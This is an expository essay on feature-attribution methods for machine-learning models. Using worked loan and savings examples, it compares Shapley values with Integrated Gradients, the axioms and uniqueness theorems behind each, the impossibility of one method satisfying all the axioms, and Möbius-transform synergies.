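# Why no feature-attribution method is best for every purpose, and how to choose one by goal

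## Attributions, interactions and the axioms they are asked to satisfy

A feature-attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input contributed to it. The features may be the entries on a loan application, the words of a sentence or the pixels of a photograph. Developers use the scores to debug models, and a doctor may use them to see which part of a scan led to a model's diagnosis. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the last decade or so, and their scores often conflict. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

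Much of the theory comes from economics. Game theorists had long studied how to divide the cost of a shared service among its users. Feature attribution is the same problem if the model is treated as the cost function, the features as the users and the scores as their shares of the cost. The practice of defending a method by axioms, which are properties it must have for every model and input in its domain, also comes from this work.

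### One loan score, two explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two features: x₁ is income above the lender's minimum, in tens of thousands of dollars, and x₂ is the length of the applicant's credit history in years. The model is

F(x₁, x₂) = 50 + 4x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁²x₂.

One applicant earns 20,000 dollars above the minimum and has three years of credit history. Her input is x = (2, 3), and her score is 50 + 8 + 9 + 12 = 79.

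To explain the 79 one needs something to compare it with. The baseline x′ is a reference input whose feature values stand for "this feature is absent". Here the natural choice is x′ = (0, 0), an applicant on the minimum income with no credit history, who scores 50. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the baseline by the way people assign blame: we hold a cause responsible by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For image classifiers they suggest a black image. (A different baseline can change every score, even though the model and the input stay the same.)

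An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature, that accounts for the 29 points between 50 and 79. An interaction method also scores groups of features, and a group's score measures what the group contributed beyond its smaller subgroups. The order k of the method is the largest group size for which it reports scores. With ten features, a method of order 2 reports 55 scores, ten for single features and 45 for pairs. On the loan model, the obvious scores of order 2 are 8 for income, 9 for credit history and 12 for the pair, because the term x₁²x₂ is zero unless both features differ from their baseline values. An attribution method is an interaction method of order 1. It has no score for the pair, so it must assign the 12 points to income or credit history, or split them between the two. A method of order 2 has the same problem with any effect that needs three features at once.

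Lloyd Shapley's rule, which he devised in 1953 for cooperative games, handles the 12 points by averaging. Switch the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and note how far the output moves at each switch. If income goes first, the score rises from 50 to 58, and credit history then takes it to 79, which makes 8 points for income and 21 for history. If history goes first, it earns 9 points and income earns the remaining 20. The Shapley value of a feature is its average over all orders: (8 + 20)/2 = 14 for income and (21 + 9)/2 = 15 for history. For n features, write v(S) for the model's output when the features in the group S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. (Other rules for v(S) exist, and they lead to other "Shapley values".) Then

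Shapᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that leave out feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and Taly and Yan introduced in their paper, moves all the features together along the straight line from x′ to x. For each feature one averages the model's derivative along that line and multiplies by the distance that the feature travels:

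IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

For the applicant, the line consists of the points (2t, 3t). The derivative with respect to income is 4 + 2x₁x₂, or 4 + 12t² on the line. Its average is 8, and income changes by 2, so income gets 2 × 8 = 16. The derivative with respect to credit history is 3 + x₁² = 3 + 4t², which averages 13/3. Credit history changes by 3, so it gets 3 × 13/3 = 13.

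The Shapley value attributes more of the score to credit history than to income (15 to 14), while Integrated Gradients attributes more to income (16 to 13). A lender who wants to tell the applicant the main reason for her score would give a different reason depending on the method, though both calculations are correct. The methods disagree even though they are closely related. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that one can divide each feature's change into many small steps and average over all the orders in which those steps can be taken. For a smooth model, this finer Shapley value approaches Integrated Gradients as the steps shrink.

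### Why researchers turned to axioms

The two sets of scores usually can't be checked against the true contributions, because nobody knows what those are. Sundararajan and his co-authors reviewed the tests in use in 2017 and found that neither those nor any others they could think of could separate the faults of the attribution method from the faults of the model and the side effects of disturbing the data. One test scrambles the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output falls. But the output may fall only because the scrambled image is unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the score lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. But a classifier may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, and then a method that highlights the leaf is correct even though the leaf lies outside the box.

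Later researchers have tried to construct a ground truth. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heat maps for image classifiers, calls ground truth "fundamentally ill-defined" for real-world datasets, since the right explanation depends on what the network has learned. It therefore tests methods on geometric shapes pasted onto crowded picture-book scenes, where one can reasonably assume that the network relies on the shape. Such assumptions can fail, because many different models fit the same data about equally well and a trained model may not have learned the rule that generated the data. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, therefore treats synthetic ground truth as reliable only when the model is handcrafted too. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) finds a similar weakness in existing tests on tabular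 data, because they either fix the right answer without looking at the model or work only for particular explanation techniques.

A handcrafted model does not always help. We know every coefficient of the loan model, but nothing about the model determines how many of the 12 joint points belong to income. This is mainly because the question "how much did income contribute?" is underspecified.

Researchers can make the question more definite by writing down axioms, which are properties that any acceptable method should have, and checking which methods satisfy them. A statement such as "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem, as Sarpong and Commey observe, so it holds on every dataset.

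### Four basic axioms

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that game-theoretic work generally assumes the completeness, linearity and null feature axioms, and usually symmetry as well.

Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′). Both explanations of the loan score satisfy it, since 14 + 15 and 16 + 13 both equal 29. Shapley values always do, because in any one order the switches lead step by step from F(x′) to F(x), so the changes add up to the difference. For Integrated Gradients, the fundamental theorem of calculus guarantees the same total along the line from x′ to x. Completeness gives the scores a unit, so income's 14 means 14 points of credit score. That matters most where people use the output as a quantity, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. The plain gradient violates completeness.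 Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at the input is zero and the only feature gets no credit for the rise.

Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models to equal the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. If a lender averages two scoring models, for example, the attributions for the combined model should be the average of the attributions for the two. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) gives ensembles of voting models as the case where this is desirable. Linearity is easy to lose. For the loan model, multiplying the gradient at the applicant's input by the change in each feature gives 32 and 21, a total of 53 points for a rise of 29. Shrinking both numbers in proportion restores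 completeness and gives about 17.5 and 11.5. But when the same procedure is applied separately to the two parts of the model, 4x₁ + 3x₂ yields 8 and 9, and x₁²x₂ yields 8 and 4. These add up to 16 and 13 instead of 17.5 and 11.5, so the rescaling that restored completeness has broken linearity.

Under the null feature axiom, a feature on which the model does not depend gets no score, alone or in a group. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses a forbidden feature would want at least this guarantee. A popular variant of the Shapley value violates the axiom. It treats a feature as absent by averaging the model's output over the data rows that match the input on the features still present. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the model y², which ignores a second feature x, and data in which nearly every row has x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2. A single rare row has x = 5 and y =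 5. When the variant is used to explain that row, fixing x = 5 leaves only the rare row, so the average output jumps from 2.5 to 25. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added, the unused feature x gets a score of 11.25, the same as y. The problem also occurred in practice with a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, all seven of which got non-zero scores.

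Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that the same variant breaks linearity, but this criticism is weaker. Their counterexample adds the model x to the model y² and explains each model using only the feature it contains. If we score both features in both models, y gets 11.25 points from the first and 2 from the second, which add up to the 13.25 it gets from the combined model, as linearity requires.

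Symmetry requires that relabelling the features relabels the scores and changes nothing else. Two features therefore get equal scores if they play interchangeable roles in the model and have equal actual values and equal baseline values. A method that switches the features in one fixed order, such as the order of the spreadsheet's columns, saves computing time and satisfies the other three axioms. But it violates symmetry, because it gives income 8 points if income is in the first column and 20 if it is in the second.

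Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that completeness and null feature together fix the scores of any model that depends on one feature. That feature gets the whole change, and the others get nothing. Together with linearity, these axioms also fix the scores of any sum of one-feature terms. In the loan model, every method that satisfies all three axioms must therefore give 8 points to income and 9 to history for their one-feature terms. The total scores are 8 + a for income and 9 + (12 − a) for history, where a is income's share of the 12 points from the interaction. Such methods can disagree only about a, which is 6 for the Shapley value and 8 for Integrated Gradients.

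Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive, and they build a framework that keeps only linearity. It is hard to see how the extra freedom would be useful for sums of one-feature terms. For the joint part, the axioms seem, if anything, too weak. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both satisfy all four, and so does every weighted average of the two, such as the equal-weight average, which gives the applicant 15 points for income and 14 for history. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms when features are continuous, so singling out one method requires further axioms.

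Some well-known methods do not use a baseline, so completeness has no F(x′) to refer to and most of the theorems do not apply to them. Two examples are Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map of an image from the gradients at a late layer of the network, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention that such a method could be adapted by subtracting its scores at a baseline from its scores at the input, but they leave this aside because the designers did not intend that use.

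### Three senses of "best"

People who ask for the best attribution method may mean different things by "best", and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list sixteen axioms from the literature besides completeness, linearity and null feature, and state that no one method satisfies them all. Showing that no method ever could would require a proof that some of the axioms conflict.

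People may also want the only method that satisfies some agreed set of axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) say that such a set characterises the method. A uniqueness theorem supports a method only as much as its axioms are justified, because even a method nobody wants can be the only one that satisfies some set of axioms. For example, exactly one method satisfies completeness and also gives all features the same score. It gives the applicant 14.5 points for income and 14.5 for credit history, and it would do the same if the model ignored her credit history and all 29 points came from income.

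Finally, they may want the method that best serves a user's task. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, say that the case for Shapley-based methods rests on their mathematical properties and their fitness for the purposes people want explanations for. A method can have those properties and still not suit the purpose. Suppose the applicant wants to know how to improve her score. Another 10,000 dollars of income would add 19 points and another year of credit history would add 7, although the Shapley value ranks history above income. The plain gradient, at 16 for income and 7 for history, is a much better guide for her, even though it violates completeness.

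Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Even if they are right, this does not tell people applying the methods which axioms to prefer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer the opinion that a single best method is unlikely to exist, because different combinations of axioms uniquely identify different methods. They advise choosing a method by the context of the application. This advice follows only if the axioms on which the methods differ correspond to differences in what users want.

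## How rival uniqueness theorems rule out a method that satisfies everything

Two uniqueness theorems that share most of their axioms but single out different methods are enough to prove, without examining every possible method, that no attribution method satisfies every axiom.

Let B be the shared axioms, and let p and q be two further axioms. Suppose any method satisfying B and p must be the method M, and any method satisfying B and q must be M′. A method that satisfied B, p and q would then have to be both M and M′. If M and M′ give different scores on even one model, this is impossible, so no method satisfies B, p and q together.

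Both theorems must cover the same class of models, inputs and baselines, and B must include any technical conditions they assume. The class must also contain a model on which M and M′ differ. If B includes completeness, linearity and null feature, M and M′ never differ on sums of one-feature terms, so someone who only explains such models faces no conflict. The argument does not determine which axiom to give up. One can keep p and use M, keep q and use M′, or keep both and drop something from B.

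### Shapley's theorem and SHAP

Shapley's 1953 theorem is about games, which assign a number v(S) to each group S of players. In attribution, the players are features, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S are switched on. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) sets out the theorem in its modern form, which states that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the game versions of completeness, linearity, null feature and symmetry.

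The proof uses unanimity games, which have the value 1 if all the members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group make no difference, so the null feature axiom gives them 0. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry and completeness they share the 1 equally. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, so linearity then determines the attributions for every game. The loan model from the previous section outputs 50 with neither feature, 58 with income, 59 with credit history and 79 with both. Apart from the starting 50, this game is 8 times the unanimity game for income, plus 9 times the one for credit history, plus 12 times the one for the pair. Splitting the 12 equally gives Shapley values of 8 + 6 = 14 for income and 9 + 6 = 15 for credit history.

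Integrated Gradients satisfies the same four axioms but gives 16 and 13. This does not contradict Shapley's theorem, which covers only rules for games. Integrated Gradients uses the model's derivatives at inputs between the baseline and the applicant, which the game does not include. If the lender replaced x₁²x₂ with 2x₁x₂, the four outputs and the Shapley values would stay the same, but the Integrated Gradients scores would change to 14 and 15. The argument therefore can't use a theorem about games and a theorem about continuous models as its two premises until someone restates them for the same domain.

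Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value, in 2017. They claimed that only the Shapley value satisfies all three of the properties they called local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is their name for completeness. Missingness requires a score of zero for any feature that is absent from the input. Consistency requires that if switching a feature on has at least as large an effect in one model as in another, whichever features are already on, its score in the first model must be at least as large as its score in the second.

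H. Peyton Young proved a similar theorem in 1985 that also assumed symmetry, and Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry was redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi disprove this claim with a method that switches the features on in one fixed order. For the model x₁x₂x₃ with all features going from 0 to 1, x₃ comes last and gets the whole score of 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. The fixed-order method still satisfies consistency because a feature's score is the change in output when it is switched on, which is one of the effects that consistency compares.

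The mistaken version still appears in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), which lists efficiency, monotonicity and missingness as the axioms that determine the Shapley value, with symmetry as an additional property. A thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), proves a version that includes a form of symmetry among the axioms.

Even the correct theorem only determines how to divide the payoff of a given game. The user still has to choose v(S), and Sundararajan and Najmi think the variety of choices in use makes the uniqueness result meaningless. The user also has to apply the rule to the model as a whole. Deep SHAP, a variant for neural networks, applies it layer by layer, so the scores depend on how the network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the inputs of x₁x₂x₃ get scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2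 if the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first.

### The claim for Integrated Gradients and its repair

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued in two steps that Integrated Gradients is unique. A path method moves the input from the baseline to its actual value along some curve and credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement causes. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line, while the fixed-order method moves one feature at a time. They first argued that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, null feature and implementation invariance (scores depend only on the function a model computes, not on how it computes it). They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* notes, they admitted that the Shapley value, which averages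 over many paths, meets the same conditions, but they set it aside as requiring too much computation.

Both steps were wrong as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn found counterexamples to the first. Doubling the Integrated Gradients scores and subtracting the Shapley values illustrates the kind of problem that can arise. The result satisfies all four basic axioms, and it gives the loan applicant 18 points for income and 11 for credit history. But for the model x₁x₂⁴, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it gives x₁ a score of 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, although raising x₁ never lowers the output.

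Their repair adds an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. They prove that a method satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and null feature if and only if it is an average of path methods whose paths never turn back in any feature. The proof covers smooth (strictly, analytic) models and, under some conditions, extends to neural networks with kinks. An earlier economics paper, Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), gives a direct proof of a similar result, that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods.

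Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas showed in 2021 that the second step fails too. Symmetry only applies when two features have the same actual value and the same baseline value, so a method can use the straight line in those cases and another path otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this by adding affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. One can then rescale the features so that every baseline value is 0 and every actual value is 1. Symmetry then always applies, which leaves Integrated Gradients as the only option among methods that use a single path.

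The Shapley value also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance, so only the restriction to a single path excludes it here. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn impose this restriction because a single path takes the least computation. That is a good reason to use Integrated Gradients on a large network, but it doesn't show that its explanations are better.

There is a stronger argument for the straight-line path when the features are activations inside a neural network. The choice of axes for a hidden layer's activation vector is often arbitrary, so one may want the method to use the same paths whichever axes one picks. If the method also satisfies the axioms of the repaired theorem, its paths never turn back in any coordinate. We can then choose axes so that one of them runs along the line from the baseline to the input. Every other coordinate has the same value at both ends, and since it can't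 turn back, it must stay constant. The path must therefore be the straight line. The Shapley value doesn't meet this requirement, though it satisfies affine scale invariance, which covers changing the units of each feature separately but not mixing features. In the loan model, however, rotating the axes would replace income and credit history with mixtures of dollars and years, and it's hard to see why an explanation should have to use the same paths for those mixtures.

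Several other sets of axioms lead to Integrated Gradients. One of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's theorems combines completeness, linearity and null feature with symmetric monotonicity. Under this last axiom, if the model's derivative with respect to one feature is at least as large as its derivative with respect to another everywhere between the baseline and the input, then the first feature's score per unit of change in that feature must be at least as large as the second's. The axiom also applies to features of two different models. Another theorem starts from a rule for products of powers, under which income gets two thirds of the 12 points from x₁²x₂ because it supplies two of the three factors. A third uses proportionality, which is also part of an older dispute in economics.

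### Demand monotonicity against proportionality

Moulin and Vohra (2003), in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, describe the standard problem, in which each participant demands some quantity of a good and a method divides the joint cost using the demands and the cost function. The cost never falls as demands grow, and nobody's share is negative. For attribution, this amounts to a baseline of zero, non-negative feature values and a non-decreasing model.

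Economists call the Shapley value for this problem the Shapley–Shubik method and Integrated Gradients the Aumann–Shapley method. *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing* (Moulin, 2002) matches each method with a way of rationing. The Shapley value corresponds to serving people one at a time in random order, and Integrated Gradients corresponds to giving everyone the same proportion of what they asked for.

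Demand monotonicity says that if the model never falls as feature i rises, then raising i's actual value, with all else fixed, never lowers i's score. Imagine a job that passes through two workers in turn, where worker i on their own would do their part of xᵢ jobs an hour. Each job takes 1/x₁ + 1/x₂ hours. If they handle one job at a time, together they complete

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)

jobs an hour, with f = 0 at the baseline (0, 0). At (1, 1) they complete half a job an hour, and at (3, 1) three quarters.

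The derivative of f with respect to x₁ is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)², which is constant along any straight line from the baseline. For the input (1, 1) it is 1/4, so the first worker's Integrated Gradients score is 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. For the input (3, 1) it is 1/16, so the score falls to 3 × 1/16 = 0.1875. If the workers shared a bonus in proportion to these scores, the first would get half of it before tripling their speed and a quarter afterwards. The Shapley value gives each worker half the output because neither can complete anything alone. Under it, the first worker's score rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

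Raising a feature's value can even reduce its Integrated Gradients score to zero. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and x₂ = 1, the method gives x₁ a score of 0.9 when x₁ = 0.9 and a score of 0 when x₁ = 5. Sundararajan and Najmi find it intuitively reasonable that x₂, the critical variable, gets all the credit at (5, 1). (They report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for this input, but their own definition gives 0.5 each, since the minimum is 0 if either number is 0.) Someone looking for the bottleneck in a process might therefore accept a violation of demand monotonicity, but a user who compares explanations over time might not. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a different method that violates the axiom may lead users to conclude that a model's output sometimes falls when a feature rises, even though it never does.

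When the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features, proportionality requires scores in proportion to the feature values. Suppose a lender's model computes (x₁ + x₂)³, where x₁ and x₂ are an applicant's savings in two accounts, in tens of thousands of dollars. If she has $10,000 in the first account and $30,000 in the second, the output is 4³ = 64. Integrated Gradients gives the accounts 16 and 48, which is 16 points per $10,000 in each. The Shapley value gives them (1 + 37)/2 = 19 and (27 + 63)/2 = 45, which is 19 points per $10,000 in the first account and 15 in the second, although the model treats the two accounts identically.

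The example also shows that the Shapley value fails symmetric monotonicity. The two derivatives of a function of x₁ + x₂ are equal everywhere, so symmetric monotonicity requires the two inputs to get equal scores per unit. Symmetric monotonicity therefore implies proportionality, and anyone who rejects proportionality must reject both. This means the two theorems about Integrated Gradients give less independent support than they seem to. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for cost-sharing than for attribution. It suits a sum of money in two accounts, but few models depend on a sum such as income plus a number of years.

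Sundararajan and Najmi state both uniqueness results, which share five axioms: completeness, linearity, null feature, symmetry and affine scale invariance. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies these five and demand monotonicity, and Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies these five and proportionality. The two methods give different attributions in the savings example, so no method satisfies all seven axioms.

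They obtained the theorems by reducing attribution to cost-sharing. Affine scale invariance let them move the baseline to zero and make the feature values non-negative. They then wrote the model as the difference of two non-decreasing functions and used linearity to subtract one function's scores from the other's. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn argued that results from cost-sharing don't carry over so easily. For example, the definition of cost-sharing already rules out negative shares. When Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved the theorem about proportionality for machine-learning models, they listed non-decreasing positivity as an explicit axiom.

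This criticism weakens the uniqueness theorems more than the impossibility result. Two methods may agree on all cost-sharing problems and differ on other models, so uniqueness can fail when the domain grows. But if no method satisfies certain axioms on cost-sharing problems, none can satisfy them on a larger domain that includes those problems.

The conflict also arises with fewer shared axioms than Sundararajan and Najmi use in their theorems. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) shows, without assuming symmetry, that additivity (the part of linearity that concerns sums), null feature, scale invariance and demand monotonicity lead to the random-order values, which are the weighted averages of fixed-order methods. With two features, the only choice left is the weight w on the order with x₁ first. For the savings model, x₁ gets 1 if it goes first and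 37 if it goes second, so a proportional score of 16 requires w = 7/12. For the model (x₁ + x₂)², x₁ gets 1 or 7, so a proportional score of 4 requires w = 1/2. No single weight works for both models, so demand monotonicity and proportionality conflict even without symmetry.

Friedman and Moulin also drop the requirement of scale invariance. They consider four axioms: scale invariance, demand monotonicity, proportionality (which they call average cost pricing) and a cap on each share when the cost depends only on the total demand. They report that only three pairs of these axioms are compatible when additivity and null feature are also required. One pair leads to the random-order values and another to the Aumann–Shapley method. The third, demand monotonicity and the cap, leads to serial cost sharing, which raises everyone's quantity at the same speed until each person has what they demanded.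 On the savings model, it gives the two accounts scores of 4 and 60. Demand monotonicity and proportionality are not a compatible pair. So if scores for non-decreasing models must never be negative, no method can satisfy both axioms along with completeness, linearity and null feature, even without scale invariance.

For cost-sharing problems, giving up any one of these five axioms removes the conflict:

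| Axiom given up | A method that keeps the other four | Example of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Give every feature 0 | The scores explain nothing |
| Linearity | Divide the change in output in proportion to the values of the features the model uses | For 4x₁ + 3x₂ at (2, 3), the scores are 6.8 and 10.2 instead of 8 and 9 |
| Null feature | Divide the change in output in proportion to the values of all features | For 4x₁ at (2, 3), the unused x₂ gets 4.8 of the 8 points |
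| Demand monotonicity | Integrated Gradients | A worker who triples their speed gets a lower score |
| Proportionality | Shapley value | Equal sums in two accounts earn 19 and 15 points |

Economists sometimes give up null feature. Moulin and Vohra describe it as the principle that people should not pay for costs they are not responsible for, and contrast it with the principle that equal demands should cost the same. The post office follows the equal-demands principle when it charges the same for rural and urban letters, and null feature when it charges more for international mail. In attribution, null feature is much harder to give up, since it is the least an auditor would ask for. I suspect most users are really choosing between the last two rows.

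Lundstrom and Razaviyayn cite Friedman and Moulin's work as showing that no cost-sharing method has every desirable property, and say the same may be true of attribution. For these five axioms, the conflict does carry over to any class of models that includes the cost functions, as long as non-decreasing models never produce negative scores. Later work has also found conflicts without using uniqueness theorems, and interaction methods have their own distinguishing axioms.

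### Would a different starting point avoid the conflict?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau raise almost the opposite objection to the axiomatic approach, arguing that completeness, linearity and null feature make methods too much alike. Near any point, a smooth model is a linear function plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature. These axioms fix the scores for the linear part, so methods can differ only on the remainder. They bound the remainder's scores by L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature when every feature runs from 0 to 1, and L measures how sensitive the method is to small changes in the model's output.

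For a model that is nearly linear, M is small and the choice of method makes little difference. For other models, the bound may be too loose to be useful. When both features are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the loan model becomes 50 + 8u + 9w + 12u²w, and M is about 39. L must be at least 2, because the model 2u − 1 stays between −1 and 1, yet its only feature must get a score of 2 at u = 1. With two features, the bound is at least 77 points, while the whole score to be explained is 29.

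The theorem doesn't cover Integrated Gradients, because it assumes that L is finite, so that a model with small outputs can't get huge scores. The function sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) stays between −1 and 1, but with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of k and x₂ a score of −k, however large k is. Taimeskhanov and Garreau also cite earlier findings that the common methods behave alike on networks built from ReLU units, which are linear apart from a kink at zero. Those findings are better evidence for their view. But the argument from two uniqueness theorems only requires the methods to differ on one model, by any amount.

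They propose starting from models so simple that we can be confident of the explanation. They choose the indicator function of a box, which is 1 if the input lies inside the box and 0 otherwise. With two features, each feature gets a positive score if its value lies within the box's range for that feature, and the score equals the box's length along the other feature. If the box covers nearly every possible credit history, for example, being inside it depends mainly on income, so income should get a high score. A weighted sum of such functions can approximate any continuous model, and linearity then gives scores for the whole model. As the boxes shrink, each feature's score approaches the model's average output when that feature has its actual value and the other varies evenly over its range.

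For the loan applicant, with income and credit history ranging from the baseline to her own values, this gives income 68.5 and credit history 67. Completeness fails because these add up to 135.5. The null-feature property also fails, because if the model were 50 + 4x₁, credit history would get 54 even though the model doesn't use it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau accept such failures, and they show that other scores for the boxes recover several existing methods.

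People who disagree about axioms can disagree about the boxes instead. It isn't obvious that a feature's score should be the length of the box along the other feature, and the natural way to argue about it is to ask what properties the resulting method has. The impossibility also applies however a method is constructed, so no choice of scores for the boxes will produce one that satisfies completeness, linearity, null feature, demand monotonicity and proportionality while giving non-negative scores to non-decreasing models.

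## Splitting a model into pure interactions

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both divide the same 12 joint points of the loan score, but they divide them differently. A formula from combinatorics gives such joint effects for any model with any number of features, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the formula follows from a short list of axioms. If everyone accepted these effects as the model's true interactions, choosing an attribution method would only require deciding how to divide effects of known size among the features.

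### From outputs to synergies

The formula is the Möbius transform. For a group S, it is

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where v(T) is again the model's output with only the features in T switched on, and the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including S itself and the empty group. The signs alternate with the size of T. For a pair, this gives

m({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

Subtracting the two single-feature outputs removes the starting value twice, so the formula adds it back once. For the loan applicant, the pair gets 79 − 58 − 59 + 50 = 12. Income alone gets 58 − 50 = 8, and credit history gets 59 − 50 = 9. In general, m(S) is v(S) minus the values of m for all the smaller subsets of S. Adding m(T) over all the subsets T of S therefore gives back v(S), as in 50 + 8 + 9 + 12 = 79.

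These numbers describe one applicant. To describe the whole model, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn let the input vary. They write x_T for the input in which the features in T have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values, and they define the synergy of S as the function

φ_S(x) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) F(x_T).

In the loan model, the synergy of the pair is the function x₁²x₂, which equals 12 at (2, 3). Their own example is

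F(x₁, x₂) = a + b·x₁² + c·sin(x₂) + d·x₁x₂²

with baseline (0, 0), and it takes four steps:

- With both features at the baseline, the output is a. This is the synergy of the empty group.
- With only x₂ at the baseline, the output is a + b·x₁². Subtracting a leaves b·x₁², the synergy of x₁.
- With only x₁ at the baseline, the output is a + c·sin(x₂), so the synergy of x₂ is c·sin(x₂).
- With neither at the baseline, subtracting all three earlier synergies from F leaves d·x₁x₂², the synergy of the pair.

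Here the synergies match the terms of the formula, but they don't always. If the model contained cos(x₂) instead of sin(x₂), the synergy of the empty group would be a + c, because cos(0) = 1, and x₂ would get c·(cos(x₂) − 1). The calculation uses only the model's outputs, so it also works for a neural network that nobody could write out as a readable sum. Synergies can also be negative. For max(x₁, x₂) with non-negative inputs, the single features get x₁ and x₂, and the pair gets −min(x₁, x₂). At (2, 3), the synergies add up to 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, which is the model's output. The negative score means that the two features partly duplicate each other.

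Every synergy vanishes when any feature in its group is at its baseline value, because each x_T that includes the feature is then the same input as the x_T without it, and the two cancel in the sum because they have opposite signs. A synergy also depends on all the features in its group and no others, unless it is zero everywhere. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a function with both properties a pure interaction, and they show that every model can be written as a sum of pure interactions of different groups in only one way. This is because the formula for S gives zero for a pure interaction of any other group, so applying it to the whole sum leaves only the term for S.

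### Four axioms that leave one account

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use their Theorem 1 to argue that an explanation should report synergies, which the previous result doesn't show. The theorem covers methods of order n, which score every group of the n features. It assumes completeness, null feature and two more axioms.

Linearity for zero-valued functions requires that if a group's score is zero for one model, adding that model to a second one doesn't change the group's score. This is weaker than full linearity, which also covers multiples of a model and sums of two models for which the group has nonzero scores.

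Under the baseline test for interactions, a group of features gets zero if it cannot change the output while every other feature is at its baseline value. The argument is that a feature at its baseline value counts as absent, so if the features in a group do nothing when all the others are absent, they do not interact on their own.

Theorem 1 states that exactly one method of order n satisfies these four axioms for all models, inputs and baselines. It is the method that gives each group its synergy. (The axioms only concern non-empty groups. Giving the empty group F(x′) is a convention.)

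The proof starts with small groups of features and works up to larger ones. Suppose a method satisfies the axioms, and let S be any group. Let F_S be the model obtained from F by fixing every feature outside S at its baseline value. The difference F − F_S is zero whenever those outside features are at their baselines, so by the baseline test S gets a score of zero for it. Linearity for zero-valued functions then implies that S gets the same score for F as for F_S, so we can ignore the features outside S when finding its score.

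If S is a single feature, F_S depends only on that feature. By the null feature axiom, every other group scores zero, so by completeness the feature gets the whole change in F_S. For income in the loan model, F_S is 50 + 4x₁ and the score is 8. If S is a pair, every group that contains an outside feature again scores zero. The two single scores are already known, so by completeness the pair gets the rest of the change in F_S, which is 29 − 8 − 9 = 12. The pair scores then determine the scores of groups of three in the same way, and so on up to n. Therefore at most one method can satisfy the axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then check that the synergies satisfy them.

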